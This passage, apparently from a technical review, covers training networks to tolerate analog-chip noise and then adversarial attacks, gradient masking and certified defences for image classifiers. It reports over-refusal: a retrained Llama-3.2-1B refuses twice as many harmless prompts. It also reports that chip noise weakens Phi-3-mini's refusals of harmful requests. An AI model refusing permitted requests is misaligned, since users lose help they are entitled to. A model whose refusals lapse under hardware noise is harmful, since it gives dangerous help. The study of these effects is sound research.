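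The kind of noise used in training need not exactly match the hardware's. Rasch and colleagues found that training with noise modelled on phase-change memory generally worked better than training with other noise patterns, even when they tested the networks on a simulation of a different memory technology. In an ablation on ResNet-32, they retrained with only one source of noise and tested with all of them. After one hour, the error was 7.40 percent with output noise alone and 7.62 percent with read noise alone, close to the 7.08 percent from training with every source.

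Training with the wrong noise level can be more serious. Wang and colleagues trained LeNet-5 with activation noise of standard deviation 1.0 and tested it at other levels. Its accuracy was close to the best achievable at 1.0 but fell short of the best achievable at lower and higher levels, so training with too much noise also reduced accuracy. This matters for real chips, whose noise changes with temperature and age and differs from one chip to the next.

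To fix this, they vary the noise level during training. For each image, the program draws a level from a normal distribution, then draws noise of that strength for every activation. The distribution has a mean of 0.45 times the chip's expected noise level and a standard deviation of about 0.4 times that level. About nine images in ten therefore receive less noise than the chip is expected to produce.

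To score a method, Wang and colleagues plot its accuracy against noise levels from 0.1 to 3.0 and take the area under the curve. They divide this by the area for an ideal case in which a separate network has trained at each level. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the scores were:

| Expected noise level | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise in training | 37.9% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 71.0% | 82.0% | 83.7% |
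| Varied noise in training | 43.2% | 51.8% | 86.5% | 94.1% | 97.5% | 97.0% |

At levels of 0.5 and above, varied noise nearly closes the gap to the ideal case and barely reduces accuracy at the expected level. Below 0.5 it helps little, because the network rarely trains with strong noise. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the best reported gain was from 38.5 to 89.9 percent of the ideal area.

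The noise in these tests had a fixed size, so a network could also become more robust by making its activations larger, as Borras and colleagues had observed. A real chip would limit this effect because its converters clip large outputs.

### A flatter surface or smaller errors?

Retraining can protect a network by flattening the loss surface or by making the weight errors smaller. As calculated earlier, small random weight errors of size σ raise the average loss by about ½σ² times the total curvature, so the same errors raise it less on a flatter surface. On a chip that scales its weights to the largest one, σ also depends on the weights, so training can lower it directly.

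In Rasch and colleagues' simulation, a weight of 0.25 has a programming error of about 0.019 if the largest weight in its column is 0.5. If the largest weight is 5, the error is about 0.072, or 29 percent of the weight. Avoiding a few very large weights therefore reduces the chip's programming error even if the loss surface stays the same.

Rasch and colleagues confirmed with artificial weights that compact weight distributions reduce multiplication error. They also found that the stored weights were much more compact in their retrained networks than in the originals. That comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because the retrained networks had a separate scale factor for each column and the originals had only one per layer.

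The ablation on ResNet-32 is more informative. One run retrained the network with the chip's limits, such as clipping and rounding, but without noise:

| Test error of ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 | 1 hour | 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 11.94% | 22.63% |
| Retraining without noise | 8.04% | 11.38% |
| Retraining with all noise | 7.08% | 8.36% |

About four-fifths of the improvement came without any noise at either time, so the smoothing effect of noise can't explain most of the benefit for this network. Compact weights and better use of the converters' ranges are two likely causes.

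Karfakis and Gupta's training-free method provides the strongest evidence for the rival explanation. It multiplies each layer's weight matrix by rotation matrices before storing it, then undoes the rotation digitally. For example, if a column holds the weights 1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, a rotation can turn them into 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.35. The squares still add up to 1.03, but the largest weight nearly halves, as do the errors that scale with it. Rotating the outputs also lowers their peaks, so the converter can use finer steps.

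A rotation cannot flatten the loss surface. It preserves the length of every weight change, so it only turns the surface around, and all the Hessian's eigenvalues stay the same. Yet on ImageNet, one day after programming, the method was about as accurate as the retraining results that Rasch and colleagues had published:

| Network and memory | Unmodified | Rotated, no training | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
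| ResNet-18, phase-change | 56.1% | 67.5% | 68.0% |
| ResNet-50, phase-change | 61.3% | 73.7% | 74.7% |
| ResNet-18, resistive | 44.9% | 65.6% | 65.1% |
| ResNet-50, resistive | 58.1% | 72.8% | 72.4% |

The comparison is not exact, because Karfakis and Gupta reproduced the earlier chip settings but their unmodified ResNet-18 on phase-change memory was about 4 points less accurate than the directly mapped one in the original study. Their method also subtracts the average input before the multiplication and adds its contribution back digitally. This makes the network less sensitive to weight errors, because smaller inputs reach the cells. But when they added the parts of the method one at a time, rotating the outputs gave most of the gain.

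These results show that a network can gain as much without a flatter surface as it does from retraining. They do not prove that retraining works the same way, and the evidence still supports flatness as an explanation where errors do not depend on the largest weight. In the tests by Büchel and colleagues and the main tests by Mordido and colleagues, each weight's error was proportional to that weight, so shrinking one large weight would not have reduced the other errors. Noise, attacks on the weights and SAM all helped in those tests. For phase-change chips, where the largest weight sets the scale of the errors, smaller errors probably account for more of the benefit than a flatter surface does.

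## Transformers and language models on analog chips

Retraining with simulated chip errors helps language models less than it helps image and speech networks. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) retrained two language models for a simulated phase-change chip. Across nine benchmarks, Phi-3-mini kept about 92 percent of its advantage over guessing, and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B kept about 79 percent. Rasch and colleagues' eleven networks kept 99 percent on average, though the comparison is rough because the chips and tasks differ. Much of the recovery again seems to come from making the errors smaller rather than from flattening the loss surface.

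Both models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and combine information across tokens through a mechanism called attention. The analog arrays hold the fixed weight matrices. Digital circuits compute the attention scores, because this requires multiplying values that change with every input.

### Why language models are harder

Developers rarely publish the data behind a pretrained model, so outsiders can't repeat its training with chip errors added. Adding the errors only in the last stage of training works less well. Büchel and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa, an older language model with public training data. Its average score on eight language tasks was 86.0 without chip errors. On the simulated chip, it scored 83.3 when they simulated the chip only while training for each task, and 85.2 when they also simulated it while repeating a fifth of the original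 training. The difference was largest for tasks with few examples.

A second difficulty is that a few of a language model's activations are far larger than the rest. An 8-bit converter has 127 steps on either side of zero. If it must cover inputs up to 100, each step is 0.79, and an input of 0.3 rounds to zero. A digital processor can choose a new range for every token, but analog chips usually fix the range in advance because recomputing it takes too much energy and time. The SpinQuant method rotates the activations to spread out such outliers and rounds the weights to 4 bits. With fixed ranges instead of a new one per token, its average score fell from 67.6 to 63.3 percent for Phi-3-mini and from 42.4 to 25.3 percent for Llama-3.2-1B, compared with about 24 percent for guessing.

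Errors also build up from layer to layer. *ABNAT* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2027), a conference paper released in October 2026, compared an image transformer's attention maps with and without chip noise. These maps record how strongly each part of the image draws on the others. The transformer had 12 blocks of layers, and the maps differed little in the first eight and increasingly in the last four.

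A language model feeds each token it generates back in as input, so one early mistake can cause errors in everything after it. Chip noise lowered Phi-3-mini's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that it solves in writing, from 79.9 to 58.5 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that requires no written reasoning, its score fell only from 69.4 to 63.3 percent. Accumulated mistakes may not explain the whole difference, because noise may also affect arithmetic more than factual recall.

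### Retraining on the model's own text

Büchel and colleagues avoid the need for the original data by letting the model write its own. Their method has four steps:

1. The original model generates 20 billion tokens of text, less than 1 percent of the amount in its first training. It starts from nothing and draws each token from its own predicted probabilities.
2. A copy of the model trains on this text by distillation, which means that it learns to match the original's probabilities for every next token.
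3. In each forward pass, the program rounds every layer's inputs and outputs to 8 bits and adds Gaussian noise to the weights. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 percent of the largest weight in the column for Phi-3-mini and 3 percent for Llama-3.2-1B. The backward pass uses the clean weights.
4. After each update, the program clips every column's weights to a few standard deviations.

Distillation affects the score far more than the source of the training text does. In a smaller test using public web text, Phi-3-mini scored 67.0 percent with distillation and 58.9 percent when it was trained to predict the text directly, because it then began to imitate the web text instead of the original model. Using generated text instead of web text raised the score by less than a point.

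The input ranges must be set carefully because of the outliers. Clipping any activations early in training hindered learning, so the program starts with a range of 15 to 18 standard deviations, and training then narrows it.

The training noise has the same size for every weight in a column, although the chip's noise grows with the size of the weight. Adding a noise term proportional to the weight during training did not make Phi-3-mini more robust. Büchel and colleagues infer that large weights are already robust enough, and that training mainly needs to protect the small ones, which receive the most noise relative to their size.

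### Accuracy against 4-bit and full-precision models

The table gives the average score over nine benchmarks, in percent. Chip noise here means write errors modelled on measurements from a 64-core phase-change chip. LLM-QAT retrains a model with its weights rounded to 4 bits. The SpinQuant results are for its better version, which uses a new input range for every token.

| Model | Phi-3-mini, no noise | Phi-3-mini, chip noise | Llama-3.2-1B, no noise | Llama-3.2-1B, chip noise |
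|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 70.0 | 62.0 | 45.5 | 35.7 |
| Retrained for analog | 68.4 | 66.2 | 43.2 | 40.9 |
| LLM-QAT, 4-bit | 65.7 | 60.6 | 40.2 | 37.9 |
| SpinQuant, 4-bit | 67.6 | 43.7 | 42.4 | 33.0 |

A buyer would choose between an analog chip with noise and a digital chip without it. In that comparison, the retrained models, tested with noise, score slightly higher than LLM-QAT and 1.3 to 1.5 points lower than SpinQuant, both tested without it. The retrained models score 3.8 and 4.6 points below the full-precision originals.

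Without retraining, Phi-3-mini keeps 83 percent of its advantage over guessing when it runs on the chip, and Llama-3.2-1B keeps 55 percent. Retraining raises these shares to 92 and 79 percent. The losses are largest in mathematics. On GSM8K, the retrained Phi-3-mini scores 71.4 percent on the chip, compared with 79.9 percent for the original model without noise, and the retrained Llama-3.2-1B scores 30.8 percent, compared with 45.8 percent.

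Retraining also makes the result more predictable. Across ten simulated chips, the standard deviation of the GSM8K score was 8.1 points for the original Phi-3-mini and 1.0 for the retrained model.

Drift remains a serious problem. On medical exam questions, where guessing gives 22 percent, the original Phi-3-mini scored 52.9 percent without noise. After a simulated year on the chip, it scored 29.3 percent and the retrained model scored 33.7 percent.

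Karfakis and Gupta succeed with a method that rotates the weights, but SpinQuant, which also rotates them, collapses under noise. This collapse is weak evidence about the effect of rotation alone, because SpinQuant chooses its rotations to suit digital rounding, and the test adds chip noise to weights that have already lost precision to 4-bit rounding.

### Clipping helped more than noise

To separate the effects of clipping and noise, Büchel and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on 10 billion tokens with clipping alone and with both:

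| Phi-3-mini | No noise in use | Chip noise in use |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0% | 62.9% |
| Retrained with clipping | 68.2% | 65.4% |
| Retrained with clipping and noise | 68.0% | 66.0% |

Clipping added 2.5 points on the noisy chip, and training noise added another 0.5. The 2.5-point gain somewhat overstates the effect of clipping, because that run also included distillation and simulated converters, which the original model lacked. Training noise helped more in mathematics, raising the GSM8K score on the chip from 69.9 to 72.0 percent.

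Two other measurements support the view that much of the gain comes from compact weights, which reduce the errors on this kind of chip. In the fully retrained Phi-3-mini, the average signal-to-noise ratio of the stored weights rose from 12.0 to 13.7 decibels, which means the noise fell by about 17 percent relative to the weights. In Llama-3.2-1B, the relative noise fell by about 28 percent.

The other measurement involves no training. A large weight matrix must be divided among many small arrays, and each array can have its own scale, so a very large weight reduces precision only in its own array. When Büchel and colleagues simulated arrays of 512 by 512 cells, the original Phi-3-mini's average score on the simulated chip rose from 62.9 to 64.7 percent. This was about half the gain from full retraining, and it left the network's loss surface unchanged. The retrained model, whose weights were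 already compact, gained nothing from the smaller arrays.

### Adapting a model without rewriting the chip

Retraining Phi-3-mini took 96 graphics processors about 230 hours, and every new version of a model requires reprogramming the chip. Chowdhury and colleagues split mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token, between analog and digital hardware. Li, Ferro and colleagues keep the analog weights fixed and train a small digital correction (*Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, 2024).

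If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, the corrected layer computes

Wx + BAx,

where A reduces the input to a few numbers and B expands these to the size of the output. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. With 16 numbers in the middle, A and B together have 131,072, less than 1 percent as many. During training, the program adds fresh noise to W for every batch but updates only A and B. The correction therefore can't cancel the errors of a particular chip and has to make the network more tolerant of errors in general.

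On MobileBERT, a small language model that answers questions about a passage, the correction worked about as well as retraining every weight. The corrected network scored 89.1 just after programming and 85.4 after ten simulated years, compared with 89.5 and 85.1 for the fully retrained network. Li, Ferro and colleagues suggest that the correction keeps the network closer to the flat minimum that its first training found, but the small difference after ten years is weak evidence for that.

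One analog copy of MobileBERT can also serve several tasks, since only the correction has to change. With eight corrections, it handled eight language tasks, most of them with little loss in performance. The exception was a small data set that tests whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy dropped from 66 to 53 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, lost far more to noise. With a noise level of 6.7 percent, its average over nine benchmarks fell from 75.2 to 39.8 percent, and the correction raised it to 59.7. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the correction recovered 38 of the 49 points lost. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, it recovered 4 of the 22 points lost. Guessing on WinoGrande gives 50 percent.

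For mathematics, Li, Ferro and colleagues trained the correction by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers and sound formatting:

| Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | 67.63% | 85.06% |
| Analog, simulated | 37.98% | 70.74% |

The analog model gained almost 33 points, but the digital one gained 17 from the same kind of training, so a good part of the analog model's improvement probably came from the extra training on mathematics rather than from tolerance of noise. The analog model still finished about 14 points behind the digital one.

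The test was also mild. Li, Ferro and colleagues lowered the noise to 3.0 percent in both training and testing, because at 6.7 percent the model's answers were so uniformly poor that the rewards provided no learning signal. They also left out the converters, which matter a lot for a model with activation outliers.

### Training the correction on noisy hardware

A digital correction needs its own fast processor beside each analog array. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (October 2026), Li, Wu and Chen put the correction on analog arrays too and train it there. The noise then affects both the forward pass and the gradients, and every update has to be written into cells that can be set to only a limited number of values, usually 100.

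They reduce the effect of outliers in two ways. For the fixed weights, they divide each input by a constant proportional to its typical size raised to the power 0.8, and multiply the matching weights by the same constant, which leaves the exact product unchanged. An input typically 100 times as large as its neighbours is then only 2.5 times as large. This moves some of the spread from the inputs to the weights, so it could increase write errors on a chip where the largest weight sets their size. For the trainable correction, they send the eight largest input channels through a separate analog path, which the simulation assumes to be free of input errors.

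Analog cells can change only in coarse steps, so a digital memory collects updates until they add up to one full step. If the step is 0.02 and each update is 0.003, the chip writes nothing for the first six updates, writes one step at the seventh and carries the remaining 0.001 forward.

They tested this on general-knowledge questions, scoring the overlap between the model's words and the correct answer. These are the results with AdamW, a standard optimizer:

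| Word-overlap score | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inputs, no rescaling | 48.5 | 28.2 |
| Noisy inputs, no rescaling | 31.5 | 16.5 |
| Noisy inputs, both outlier measures | 43.9 | 23.7 |
| Noisy inputs, both measures, small updates discarded | 30.3 | 9.0 |

The two outlier measures recovered most of the loss. They made little difference when the inputs were exact, as expected if they work by reducing input errors. Discarding small updates undid the benefit. When small updates were discarded and the inputs were exact, two quite different optimizers gave identical scores, presumably because hardly any update was large enough to write.

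Applying the outlier measures to the smaller model only after training gave about 70 percent of their benefit with the AdamW optimizer and about half with Muon. Much of the improvement therefore came from more accurate arithmetic when the model runs, and the rest from better training. The results for the larger model cover only the attention weights in its first six blocks, so they don't show how it would perform with all its layers on analog arrays.

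### Keeping attention on course

Ordinary noise injection checks only the network's final answer. Yao and colleagues found that a transformer trained this way can answer correctly, and with high confidence, while its attention differs greatly from that of the clean network. Their method, ABNAT, uses a frozen clean copy of the network as a teacher and trains the noisy copy to minimize

task loss + 3 × output difference + 50 × attention difference.

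The output difference measures how far apart the two copies' predicted probabilities are, as in distillation. Each block has several attention heads working in parallel, and the attention difference measures how differently the two copies of each head spread attention over the image.

The main test used a small image transformer on CIFAR-100, with the same noise level in training and in use. The noise level is the standard deviation of each cell's error as a fraction of its conductance. Accuracy is in percent:

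| Training | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.10 | Noise 0.15 | Noise 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise in training | 86.28 | 64.34 | 10.06 | 2.09 |
| Noise injection | 84.98 | 79.23 | 71.52 | 58.86 |
| Noise injection and output matching | 87.20 | 82.69 | 74.99 | 62.45 |
| Noise injection and attention matching | 87.15 | 83.37 | 77.01 | 66.05 |
| All three (ABNAT) | 87.62 | 83.95 | 78.66 | 70.14 |

At a noise level of 0.15, noise injection accounts for 61 of the 69 points that the full method gains. Ordinary distillation adds 3.5 points, and attention matching adds another 3.7. Attention matching becomes more valuable as the noise grows, but it can't replace the other two terms. Used alone at a noise level of 0.20, it gave only 12.91 percent.

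Yao and colleagues argue that distorted attention causes the loss of accuracy, and report a correlation of 0.96 between the two. But they measured that correlation across different noise settings, and stronger noise would increase both even if neither caused the other. The table is better evidence because it shows what happens when training corrects the attention directly. A test that matched attention in only four of the twelve blocks is also better evidence. Matching the last four, where the distortion is greatest, worked better than matching the first or middle four and came within half a point of matching all twelve.

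For language models, the gains are large in relative terms but of no practical use at the highest noise level. Yao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing between. At a noise level of 0.20, attention matching lowered perplexity from 7,682 to 1,813 for Pythia-160M. For the larger Pythia-2.8B, the full method reached 941, compared with 2,330 for the baseline, but a model with a perplexity of 941 still can't write sensible text.

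### Refusals under chip noise

Language models also learn to refuse harmful requests, and chip noise can disturb this behaviour along with everything else. Büchel and colleagues tested it with XSTest, a set of 450 prompts. Some are harmful, and others only sound harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The table shows the percentage of each kind that the models refused, with the standard deviation over repeated draws of the noise:

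| Model | Harmful, no noise | Harmful, chip noise | Harmless, no noise | Harmless, chip noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 82.0 | 73.3 ± 6.7 | 18.4 | 11.4 ± 4.4 |
| Phi-3-mini, retrained | 81.5 | 80.7 ± 2.5 | 16.0 | 16.5 ± 3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 77.0 | 79.1 ± 8.7 | 8.0 | 11.4 ± 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, retrained | 88.5 | 87.5 ± 2.4 | 16.4 | 16.7 ± 4.3 |

Noise weakened the refusals of the original Phi-3-mini but not, on average, those of the original Llama-3.2-1B. Both models' refusals varied a good deal between simulated chips, so a safety test on one chip is a poor guide to how the same model will behave on another. Retraining kept the average almost unchanged under noise and made refusals vary much less between chips, although the training text contained no examples chosen to teach refusal. Retraining also made Llama-3.2-1B more cautious in general, and it refused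 twice as many harmless prompts as before.

GPT-4 judged the answers, and only a full refusal of a harmful prompt counted, so a garbled reply lowers the refusal rate even though it gives no harmful help. Garbled replies are probably not the main reason Phi-3-mini refused less often under noise, since it also fully answered more of the harmless prompts, which suggests that it had become more compliant overall. The harmful prompts were plain requests, with no attempt to trick the model into answering.

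## Attacks on image classifiers

An attacker looks for the change to an image that does the most damage, so a test of robustness is only as good as its search for that change. Many early defences looked strong because the searches were weak. Adversarial training has held up under better searches. On CIFAR-10, when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, the best networks keep about 74 percent accuracy, while ordinarily trained ones keep none. Adversarial training protects much less reliably against kinds of change that the training did not include. Random noise can instead give a proven guarantee, but only against smaller changes.

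### Defences that hid the gradient

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They fail if the gradient is zero or misleading, even when a small change to the input would cause a misclassification. Researchers call this gradient masking. It makes the loss surface appear flat in tests with these attacks, although the network is not robust.

Overconfidence alone can make a gradient-based attack such as PGD fail. Suppose a network's score for the correct class exceeds the next highest score by 200. The probability of the second class is then about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient of cross-entropy, the usual loss, is therefore exactly zero, and PGD makes no progress. Dividing all the scores by 100 restores the gradient without changing any of the network's answers. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence.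 An attack on the cross-entropy loss left the defence with 79.7 percent accuracy, but a combination of attacks reduced that to 40.2 percent.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference, all tested against attackers who know the network completely. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of them completely and one partially. These three hid the gradient in different ways. The budget is 0.031, or about 8/255:

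| Defence | What hides the gradient | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Pixel values become steps | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Every run gives a different gradient | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model (CIFAR-10) | A very long computation | 46% | 9% |

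Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A change from 0.66 to 0.69 leaves the row the same, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding in the forward pass but replaced it with a smooth ramp in the backward pass. The resulting slopes are slightly wrong, but following them over many steps still increases the classifier's loss.

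Attackers handle a randomized defence by computing the gradient for several random draws and following the mean, which estimates the slope of the average loss. The average loss is the same smoothed surface that noise injection uses in training. If the slope for one pixel averages 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between draws, a single draw has the right sign 58 percent of the time and the mean of 20 draws has it 81 percent of the time. The paper that proposed random resizing had described an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Against another defence, which randomly switched off parts of the network, ten draws per step were enough to bring accuracy to zero.

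Adaptive attacks like these are designed with knowledge of the defence. Masking can even spoil adversarial training that doesn't use one. A network that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80 percent accuracy in its designers' test but only 30 percent under the new attack, while Mądry and colleagues' plain adversarial training kept 47 percent. The combined network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

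Tests can usually reveal gradient masking. A multi-step attack should do at least as well as a single-step one, and an attack that uses the gradient should beat one that doesn't. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, every attack should succeed. If the results break one of these rules, the attack is probably failing for some reason other than the network's robustness. Mądry and colleagues had run these checks on their own networks, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove their results.

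*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews cases of this problem since 2018. In one, Kassis and colleagues tested diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to remove an attacker's changes before classification. Its robustness collapsed when they computed the gradients correctly and drew enough random samples, even when the defence took a majority vote over several runs. Li and colleagues found that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can also mask gradients under some training settings.

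### A standard set of attacks

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, reduces the need to tune an attack for every defence. It runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

1. A version of PGD raises the cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them whenever progress stalls.
2. The same search uses a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
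3. An attack named FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary.
4. Square Attack tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

The loss in the second attack is immune to overconfidence. It divides the lead of the correct class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 200, 0 and −50, the ratio is 200/250, or 0.8. Dividing the scores by 100 gives 2/2.5, which is also 0.8. (The targeted version uses a slightly different gap.)

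Three of the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested show why one attack is not enough. The figures are accuracy in percent, with a budget of about 8/255:

| | Mądry and colleagues | Pang and colleagues, 2020 | Xiao and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.14 | 93.52 | 79.28 |
| Reported by the designers, under attack | 47.04 | 31.4 | 52.4 |
| PGD version, cross-entropy | 44.75 | 89.48 | 39.99 |
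| PGD version, ratio loss | 44.28 | 0.00 | 32.34 |
| FAB | 44.75 | 0.00 | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 53.10 | 35.82 | 20.44 |
| All four | 44.04 | 0.00 | 18.50 |

On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks give results within half a point of each other and random search is the weakest attack, as expected without gradient masking. On Xiao and colleagues' network, random search is more effective than any gradient attack, and FAB has no effect.

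Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 networks without randomness had lower robust accuracy than their designers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. Croce and Hein also attacked nine randomized defences, averaging 20 gradients per step, and seven of the defences lost more than 10 points.

RobustBench ranks defences using AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes RobustBench and AutoAttack as the standard test. Croce and colleagues admit a defence to the benchmark only if it has usable gradients, no randomness and no optimization loop inside the network. These rules exclude the common causes of gradient masking, which AutoAttack might miss. Even so, Talluri cites a later attack that was more effective than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended networks.

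### What adversarial training has achieved

The table compares ordinary and adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack. All figures except those for Mądry and colleagues' network come from RobustBench's list of downloadable models as of May 2026.

| Data and budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| | Adversarial, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
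| | With extra unlabelled images, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| | With images from a diffusion model, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| | Larger network, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Most robust, 2023 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Most robust, 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Ordinary, ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| | Adversarial, ResNet-50, 2020 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
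| | Adversarial, large transformer, 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The leading CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 6 images in 100 without an attack, and an attacker can make it misclassify another 20. On ImageNet, an attacker limited to changes half as large can make the leading network misclassify another 19 in 100. No entry from 2025 or 2026 leads any of these leaderboards. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) still ranks adversarial training among the most effective defences and notes that adaptive attacks have defeated most of the alternatives.

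Which network ranks as the most robust on CIFAR-10 depends on the attack used. Bunzel ranks a MeanSparse network first, with the 75.28 percent robust accuracy quoted earlier, but RobustBench lists the same network at 73.10 percent. MeanSparse takes a trained network and adds a step that removes small deviations of its internal features from their average. This step has zero slope over a range of values, so it could mask gradients. RobustBench aims to report the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, including adaptive ones, which probably explains its lower figure. At 73.10 percent, the network is slightly less robust than RobustBench's leader, which has the same basic architecture without the extra step. On a much smaller network, however, *MeanSparse* (2024) found that the step gave a gain of 2 to 4 points under an adaptive attack.

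Much of the progress in robustness since 2017 came from more training data. One large network trained on CIFAR-10 alone had 85.29 percent clean accuracy and 57.14 percent robust accuracy. The same architecture reached 91.10 and 65.87 percent when trained with extra images.

Flattening the loss surface over the weights has helped less, especially when extra training images were available. Without extra images, one architecture had 53.1 percent robust accuracy with TRADES and 56.2 percent with adversarial weight perturbation. With extra images, a different architecture had 59.5 percent without weight perturbation and 60.0 percent with it, but its clean accuracy was 1.4 points lower with the perturbation. This fits the earlier finding that flattening works mainly by preventing robust overfitting, because extra data also reduces overfitting.

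### Changes outside the budget

Robust accuracy at one budget does not guarantee robust accuracy at a larger one. Mądry and colleagues trained a network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) retrained it with budgets up to 1.0, but training failed above 0.3. Liu and colleagues later succeeded at 0.4. No method can succeed at 0.5, because an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

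The norm used to limit an attack determines which changes the attacker can make. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a Euclidean budget of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by 255 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels includes the second kind of change but not the first. Athalye and colleagues caution that training only on ℓ∞ attacks gives limited robustness in other norms.

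An attacker who can choose among several kinds of attack is even harder to resist. Talluri describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 defended networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the most damaging attack, accuracy fell below that of random guessing, even for networks that did well on average.

Natural changes to an image can also exceed any small perturbation limit. Fog alters most pixels by far more than 8 levels but leaves the object recognizable. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4 percent of 1,000 heavily fogged CIFAR-10 images, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classified 38.8, 31.1 and 22.0 percent.

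Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training. Across all the corruptions in the CIFAR-10 test, which include noise and blur, an ordinary network averages 73.5 percent accuracy and a large adversarially trained one averages 82.8 percent. Methods designed for corruptions reach up to 92.8 percent. On corrupted ImageNet images, an adversarially trained network scores 36.1 percent, slightly lower than the 39.5 percent of an ordinary one.

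### A proof from random noise

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, while certificates give a lower bound. For one MNIST network and perturbations of up to 0.3, the bounds are close. Accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96 percent, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32 percent. Such proofs require analysing the network's own calculations, and by 2019 nobody had scaled them to networks large enough for ImageNet.

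Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty by treating the network as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose a noisy copy receives that answer with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that the majority answer stays the same for every change to the input with a Euclidean length below

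R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. A separate upper bound on the probability of the second most common class can increase the radius, for example to 0.73 if the bound is 0.05.

The proof asks how fast the majority can shrink. Changing the input by a length r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The majority shrinks fastest if the decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the move, and its share then falls from p to

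Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.75, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 0.50, where the answer can change. A classifier with such a boundary could exist, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p and σ alone.

The result holds for any network because of the blurring described in earlier sections. Averaging over noise limits how quickly the class probabilities can change with the input, even if the original network's output changes abruptly.

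### How many runs a certificate needs

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from repeated runs and uses a cautious lower limit. The table gives the certified radius for σ = 0.5 if the program accepts a 0.1 percent risk that the limit is wrong:

| Noisy copies | Radius if 90 percent agree | Radius if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
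| 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 1.91 |

A thousand copies are therefore enough to certify a modest radius, but a large one needs tens of thousands. Adding more copies after that increases the radius very slowly, because even unanimous agreement among 100,000 copies cannot prove that p is exactly 1. An ordinary classifier needs one run per image. A smoothed classifier needs fewer runs to predict a class than to certify a radius, since it only has to establish which class leads.

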